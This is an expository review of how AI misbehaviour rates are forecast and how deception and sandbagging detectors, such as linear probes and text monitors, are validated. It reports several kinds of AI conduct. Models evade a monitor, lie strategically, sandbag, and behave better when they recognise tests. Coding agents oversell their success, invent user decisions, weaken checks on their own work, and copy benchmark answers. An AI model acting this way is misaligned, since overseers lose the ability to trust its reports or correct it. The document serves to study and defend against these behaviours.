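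Across three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It had the smaller error in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful when rates changed, beating the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

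The same grader produced both sets of rates, so comparing them does not test whether the grader is accurate. If it wrongly flagged four harmless replies in every 100,000 as extremism, it would do so both before and after release, and the two rates could agree closely even if most of the flags were false.

### Unfamiliar queries and missing failures

These forecasts apply only to the kind of queries used to make them. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. Rewording could change the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A test set with only one wording of each request could therefore be very misleading.

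They also used these 7,725 rewordings to forecast the worst risk among unseen queries, treating 30% as the test set and the other 70% as the deployment. The forecasts were accurate, but the split was random, so almost every request had rewordings on both sides. The result shows that the method can forecast the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting the risk from new requests.

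Sheahan and Carroll (2026) measured how much using the wrong queries affects forecast error in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They repeated OpenAI's forecasts for five models using about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. This worked surprisingly well for ordinary chat. Across all forecasts, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. But errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour involving longer tasks and tool use, such as lying about having used a tool, as for the rest. The old conversations contained little of that kind of work.

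Another disadvantage of artificial tests is that models can recognise them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it picked out at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of traditional evaluations and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate will be too low.

Failures are hardest to forecast when the test sample contains no sign of them. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that always triggers a harmful reply, and the model is otherwise safe. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the phrase. The elicitation probabilities of the other queries would not reflect this danger, so extrapolating from them to a million queries would miss it.

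Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. With 95% confidence, this rules out new kinds that occur in more than about one reply in 35,000, assuming that there were at most ten of them and that the search would detect any that appeared ten times. A catastrophic failure could be far rarer. As they point out, one that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. They suggest sampling dangerous conversations more heavily and using weights to correct for the oversampling. But this would not reveal a failure that depends on a new ability or tool if nothing in the old conversations leads the model to use it.

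## Detectors of dangerous AI behaviour when confirmed examples are lacking

Developers want to know when an AI system lies to them or sabotages its work, and they build two main types of detector for this. A text monitor is usually another language model that reads what the system wrote and judges whether it misbehaved. It may also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. A probe reads the model's activations instead, the numbers it computes internally while processing each token. The simplest version, a linear probe, calculates

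score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations at one layer. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that deceptive responses score higher than honest ones.

Validating either type requires responses that someone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples for the most dangerous case, strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create false beliefs to achieve some outcome. Current models may not do this at all in natural settings, and a model that did it well would look honest. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, point to some natural positives that have appeared since, in incidents where agents escaped their test environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people.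 But a thousand transcripts from one incident may count as little more than one positive, like the phones that belonged to one person in the running example.

### Why the labels may be wrong

Some deception is reflex or habit. A stick insect fools birds without planning to, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing the other applicants more critically. It may have planned this or acquired a habit. One way to find out is to change what the target of the deception knows and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog that keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical is probably acting out of habit.

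Another problem is that role-play can make labels wrong. Models rarely lie unprompted, so researchers often place them in fictional situations to elicit lies. In an example from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that all the documents were safe, but it also described its own posture and steady gaze, as if writing a story. MASK would label this reply dishonest, although the model may have been playing a character rather than trying to deceive anyone.

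A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues say that a model believes something to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour. Researchers typically ask a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and call a contradictory answer a lie. But when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. After most MASK prompts, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing was enough to change its answer. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may therefore have been an honest mistake.

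Wrong labels can make a detector look much better or worse than it is. Suppose a test contains 100 examples labelled as lies, but 90 are role-play and only ten are strategic lies. A detector that flags 90% of the role-play and none of the strategic lies would have a measured sensitivity of 81%, while one that flags every strategic lie and no role-play would have a measured sensitivity of 10%.

Labels for deception can be unstable. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples by looking for answers that changed under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the examples with fuller information, about 25% of the labels changed. Human labels can be more consistent. For *DECOR* (2026), two experts labelled 600 scenarios and agreed on 96.7% of the responses in the economics scenarios. This shows that people can apply a definition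 of deception reliably to a text, but two experts could agree that a piece of role-play is deceptive and both be wrong about what the model was doing.

### A linear probe and its false alarms

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained a probe on simple factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They tested it on more complicated deception, including a simulated trading bot that trades on inside information and then has to explain the trade to its boss. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses.

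The original work reported a sensitivity of at least 96% at that threshold. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) replicated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After the discrepancy was corrected, sensitivity fell to 73.2%.

Suppose one response in 100,000 is deceptive, so a million responses contain ten deceptive ones. At 96% sensitivity, the probe flags nine or ten of these and about 10,000 honest responses, so about one flag in 1,040 is correct. At 73.2% sensitivity, about one flag in 1,370 is correct. For half of the flags to be correct at 96% sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 104,000.

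The probe may also have learned something other than deception, because the instruction alone reveals the label in its training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested such probes by giving models tasks where the true answer breaks an instruction. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the possible replies are "(13)" and "[11]". A lie detector should rate "[11]" as more deceptive. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUC of 0.17 on this test, so it usually rated the correct answer as more deceptive.

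Von Klinski and colleagues also had models play characters such as a flat-earther. The same probe had an AUC of 0.86 when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. When both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt, its AUC fell to 0.44. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant believes. Anyone who considers role-play honest could dispute that definition, but the arithmetic test does not depend on it.

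A similar shortcut misled detectors of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found that a detector's sensitivity was 89% when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but 2% when both came from the same model. The detector had learned to recognise which model wrote the text.

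### Detecting falsehoods instead of intentions

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the labelling problem: looking for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, taking labels from the chain of thought, training models to have known hidden beliefs, studying misbehaviour in natural settings, and hoping that detectors trained on simple cases will generalise. They think all five are useful but none is enough.

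Examples of known falsehoods are easier to produce than examples of strategic deception, and a model that deceives will often have to state a known falsehood. But labelling these examples raises the same problems. A model can repeat a falsehood by reflex, it is unclear whether fiction counts as false, and a prompt can still change what the model believes. A falsehood detector would also miss statements that are true but misleading.

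Hollinsworth and colleagues built the largest dataset of this kind, with 163,016 transcripts. They mostly used cases where the transcript itself shows whether a statement is false, which avoided much of the uncertainty about what the model believed. Many transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes or no that the researchers filled in. Using Claude Fable 5's judgements as the reference, they estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong.

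They then tested probes on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. The best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that could see the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The difference was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. On one of the largest models, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a monitor using the model Kimi K3 did.

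This is strong evidence that detectors trained on simple falsehoods can catch more complicated misbehaviour. However, the researchers told the agents what to do, so the misbehaviour was staged. They also set each threshold using the same honest steps on which they measured performance. The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each step, so if errors were independent, an honest agent that took 100 steps would set off at least one false alarm 63% of the time.

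Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to interpret a miss. They trained a model to recommend a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. When a business customer asked about this goal, their probe flagged 94% of the false denials, at a false-positive rate of 2%. When a customer on the free tier asked, it flagged only 2% of the model's denials. The model behaved normally with free-tier customers, so Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in that setting it did not believe it had the goal. They may be right, but the low rate could also mean that the probe failed to detect false denials in that setting.

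### Labels from reasoning and from training

When a model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive, the label is usually clear, and Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models. But a dataset built this way labels deception as honest if the model does not write it down, so it cannot show whether a detector would catch such cases. Future models may need less written reasoning, encode it, or reason without words.

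Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden belief and lie about it. Smith and colleagues once hoped this would avoid the labelling problem, but now think it mostly moves the problem to checking whether the training worked. Training on lies may only teach the model to give false answers by reflex. Training on documents that describe a fictional world only sometimes gives the model the intended belief, so researchers still have to check. Also training the model to hide the belief makes checking harder.

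Cooney and colleagues tried to meet this objection with 13 trained models that had seven hidden behaviours between them. Some believed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only the lies where the chain of thought showed the belief, and they tested whether the belief also affected other tasks, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The better of their two base models produced the intended gendered behaviour in 78% of such tests.

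They compared detectors on lies that a prompt had asked for and on lies from the trained models. The next table gives medians for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and the share of negatives that the detector leaves unflagged, so 0.5 is chance:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
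|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe ranked a random lie above a random honest answer 75% of the time (an AUC of 0.75), but its balanced accuracy was near chance because its threshold, set on ordinary chat, did not suit the trained models. A text monitor that read the chain of thought did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

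Cooney and colleagues recognise that this selection is partly unavoidable. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method can already detect.

The larger dataset of falsehoods led to better results on seven of the same hidden behaviours and one new one. One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes had a median AUC of 0.908. The probe added little on this test, however, because the median was 0.913 when they simply asked the model whether it had told the truth and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie.

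### Whether detectors trained on simple lies generalise

A probe trained on simple lies could detect sophisticated ones if different kinds of deception leave a common trace inside the model. For example, the model might represent a statement as false whatever its reason for making it. Smith and colleagues do not claim that this approach will fail, and they note that researchers can steer a model's behaviour reasonably well using the activations from a single pair of prompts. But a common trace need not exist. In an extreme case, a model could be a huge table of stored answers, and it would look up lies and true answers in the same way.

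Some results are encouraging. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models of very different sizes and found that detectors of prompted lies worked better on more capable models. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset. The topic of the training examples may also matter little. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), differences in the subject and form of the factual statements explained only 2.5% of the variation in probes' performance.

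Hopkins and colleagues tested this more directly by fine-tuning models on half of the lie types to say whether they had lied, then evaluating them on the other half. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. The detectors transferred best between similar lies, such as two kinds of pretended inability. Mislabelling may explain part of the failure, since a detector cannot learn a general idea of lying from examples that are not lies.

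*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probes. Those trained on one type of truth did poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every type did well on all of them, but that does not show how it would do on a type it was not trained on. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) acknowledges that its method for finding a reliable truth probe needs labelled deceptive examples, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

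The number of lie types matters more than the number of transcripts for judging whether a detector generalises. If a detector worked on seven types absent from its training data, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of types it fails on would still be 35%, since 0.65⁷ is about 0.05. Even this limit assumes that the types researchers can build are a random sample of the types that will occur.

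### Miss rates and false alarms on 3,010 cases

AutoMonitor-Bench tests text monitors on a wider range of misbehaviour. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, collected 1,505 cases of misbehaviour and paired each with a benign response to the same kind of task. The cases fall into three groups:

- Safety and permission violations, such as writing insecure code (586 pairs).
- Sycophancy and bias, where a cue in the prompt leads the model to a wrong answer (481 pairs). The researchers kept only cases where the same model answered correctly without the cue.
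- Specification gaming, where the model satisfies the letter of a task but defeats its purpose (438 pairs). Two experts had to agree on each case.

The pairing prevents a monitor from doing well just by recognising the kinds of task in which misbehaviour occurs. But keeping only the cases on which both experts agreed probably removed some of the hardest ones.

Among the 22 language models tested as monitors, the miss rate ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Asking monitors to quote evidence reduced misses for safety violations but greatly increased false alarms. Monitors often missed sycophancy whether or not they had to quote evidence, perhaps because often no single passage shows it.

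The researchers also fine-tuned a small model on up to 153,581 examples to see whether training on easily built examples of misbehaviour would help it recognise subtler kinds. After training on insecure code, its miss rate for that category fell from 59% to zero, with a false-positive rate of 3%, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code. After training on sycophancy, it missed few examples of any category, but only because it flagged 64% to 93% of benign responses. Training on the full set raised its miss rate for specification gaming, one of the subtler kinds, from 49% to 70%.

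A test with 1,505 positives and 1,505 benign cases can measure sensitivity to these kinds of misbehaviour fairly precisely, but it is far too small to establish a very low false-positive rate. Even if a monitor flagged none of the benign cases, the upper limit on its false-positive rate would be 3/1,505, or about 0.2%, by the rule of three. If one response in 100,000 were misbehaviour, a monitor with that false-positive rate and perfect sensitivity would raise about 200 false alarms for every correct one. For specification gaming alone, with 438 benign cases, the upper limit would be 0.7%.

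A developer would need about 300,000 benign responses without a false alarm to show that a monitor's false-positive rate is below one in 100,000. The developer could collect that many from ordinary use, but people would have to review any that the monitor flagged.

### When a model recognises the test

Staged tests have another weakness if the model can tell they are tests. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) warns that standard benchmarks may then fail to elicit strategic deception at all. A model that planned to deceive its developers would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected they were watching.

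Suppose a model never deceives when it recognises a situation as a test, and 10,000 staged tests produce no deception. If it recognised none of the tests, the upper limit on its rate of deception would be 0.03%. As described earlier, GPT-5.2 could identify at least 98.9% of the conversations in traditional evaluations when asked. If the model recognised the same share of these tests, only about 110 would count, and the upper limit would be 2.7%. The share it recognised might be lower, because a model may not consider whether a situation is artificial until someone asks.

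Tests of a detector can also be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had most likely written each of a set of prompts. It named an AI safety researcher or an engineer for many of the MASK prompts, but seldom for prompts from real applications. If a model lies in a test because it thinks the researchers want it to, its activations may differ from those of a model that lies to avoid discovery. The transfer condition, that a detector flags staged positives as often as real ones, could then fail even if both models produced the same words.

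If the positive examples of deception come from staged scenarios and the negatives from ordinary chat, a probe can separate them by detecting that the model has recognised a test. Including honest responses to the same scenarios among the negatives removes this shortcut, but does not show how the probe would respond to a model that believes its lie will have real consequences.

### Misbehaviour in real use

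Natural positives avoid the problem of recognition. Smith and colleagues see a further advantage in agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its statements. An agent that reports that tests passed when its records show that they failed provides much better evidence than a chatbot that gives two different answers. But natural cases also have more possible explanations, including carelessness and confusion.

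In 2026, researchers looked for such cases in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. One of their categories was overselling success, in which an agent leads the user to believe its work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports. In one session, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow.

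Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using detailed rules, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each verdict of severe misbehaviour before deciding whether to uphold it. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the sessions in the public part of the data. If the rate were the same across all 8,600 sessions, there would be about 155 cases, more than the 139 positives needed to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about five percentage points.

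These positives would not be enough to validate a detector of strategic deception, because the rules explicitly count overselling that is not deliberate. A developer could keep only sessions where the agent's reasoning shows it knew its claim was false, but the labels would then depend on the chain of thought. The judge may also have made mistakes. If it wrongly marked 1% of innocent sessions as severe, more than half of the 155 cases would be false alarms.

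The researchers found lies of omission harder to catch than active misbehaviour, because the judge had to check the whole session for something that was not there. A new detector that flagged every case the judge had found would have a measured sensitivity of 100%, even if it missed the same omissions as the judge, because of the verification bias described earlier. Sessions by the same user may also resemble each other. In the study's other category, agents weakening checks on their own work, one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases.

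A judge can also miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described to it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) report that a coding agent looked up the correct answer in a project's saved history. Claude Opus 4.6 classified this as a routine step until the researchers showed it a report of the exploit. Their tool, which needs no labelled positives, compares groups of agents and highlights actions that are unusually common in one group. A person then decides whether those actions are misbehaviour.

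Researchers used this tool to discover that several models had been copying answers in the same way on Commit0, a programming benchmark. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the saved history, one model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. Across three datasets, a reviewer following the tool's ranking would find the first confirmed case within about four actions on average. Developers could add cases found this way to a detector's test set. But misbehaviour that is equally common in every group would not stand out, so the tool gives no estimate of how many cases remain undiscovered.
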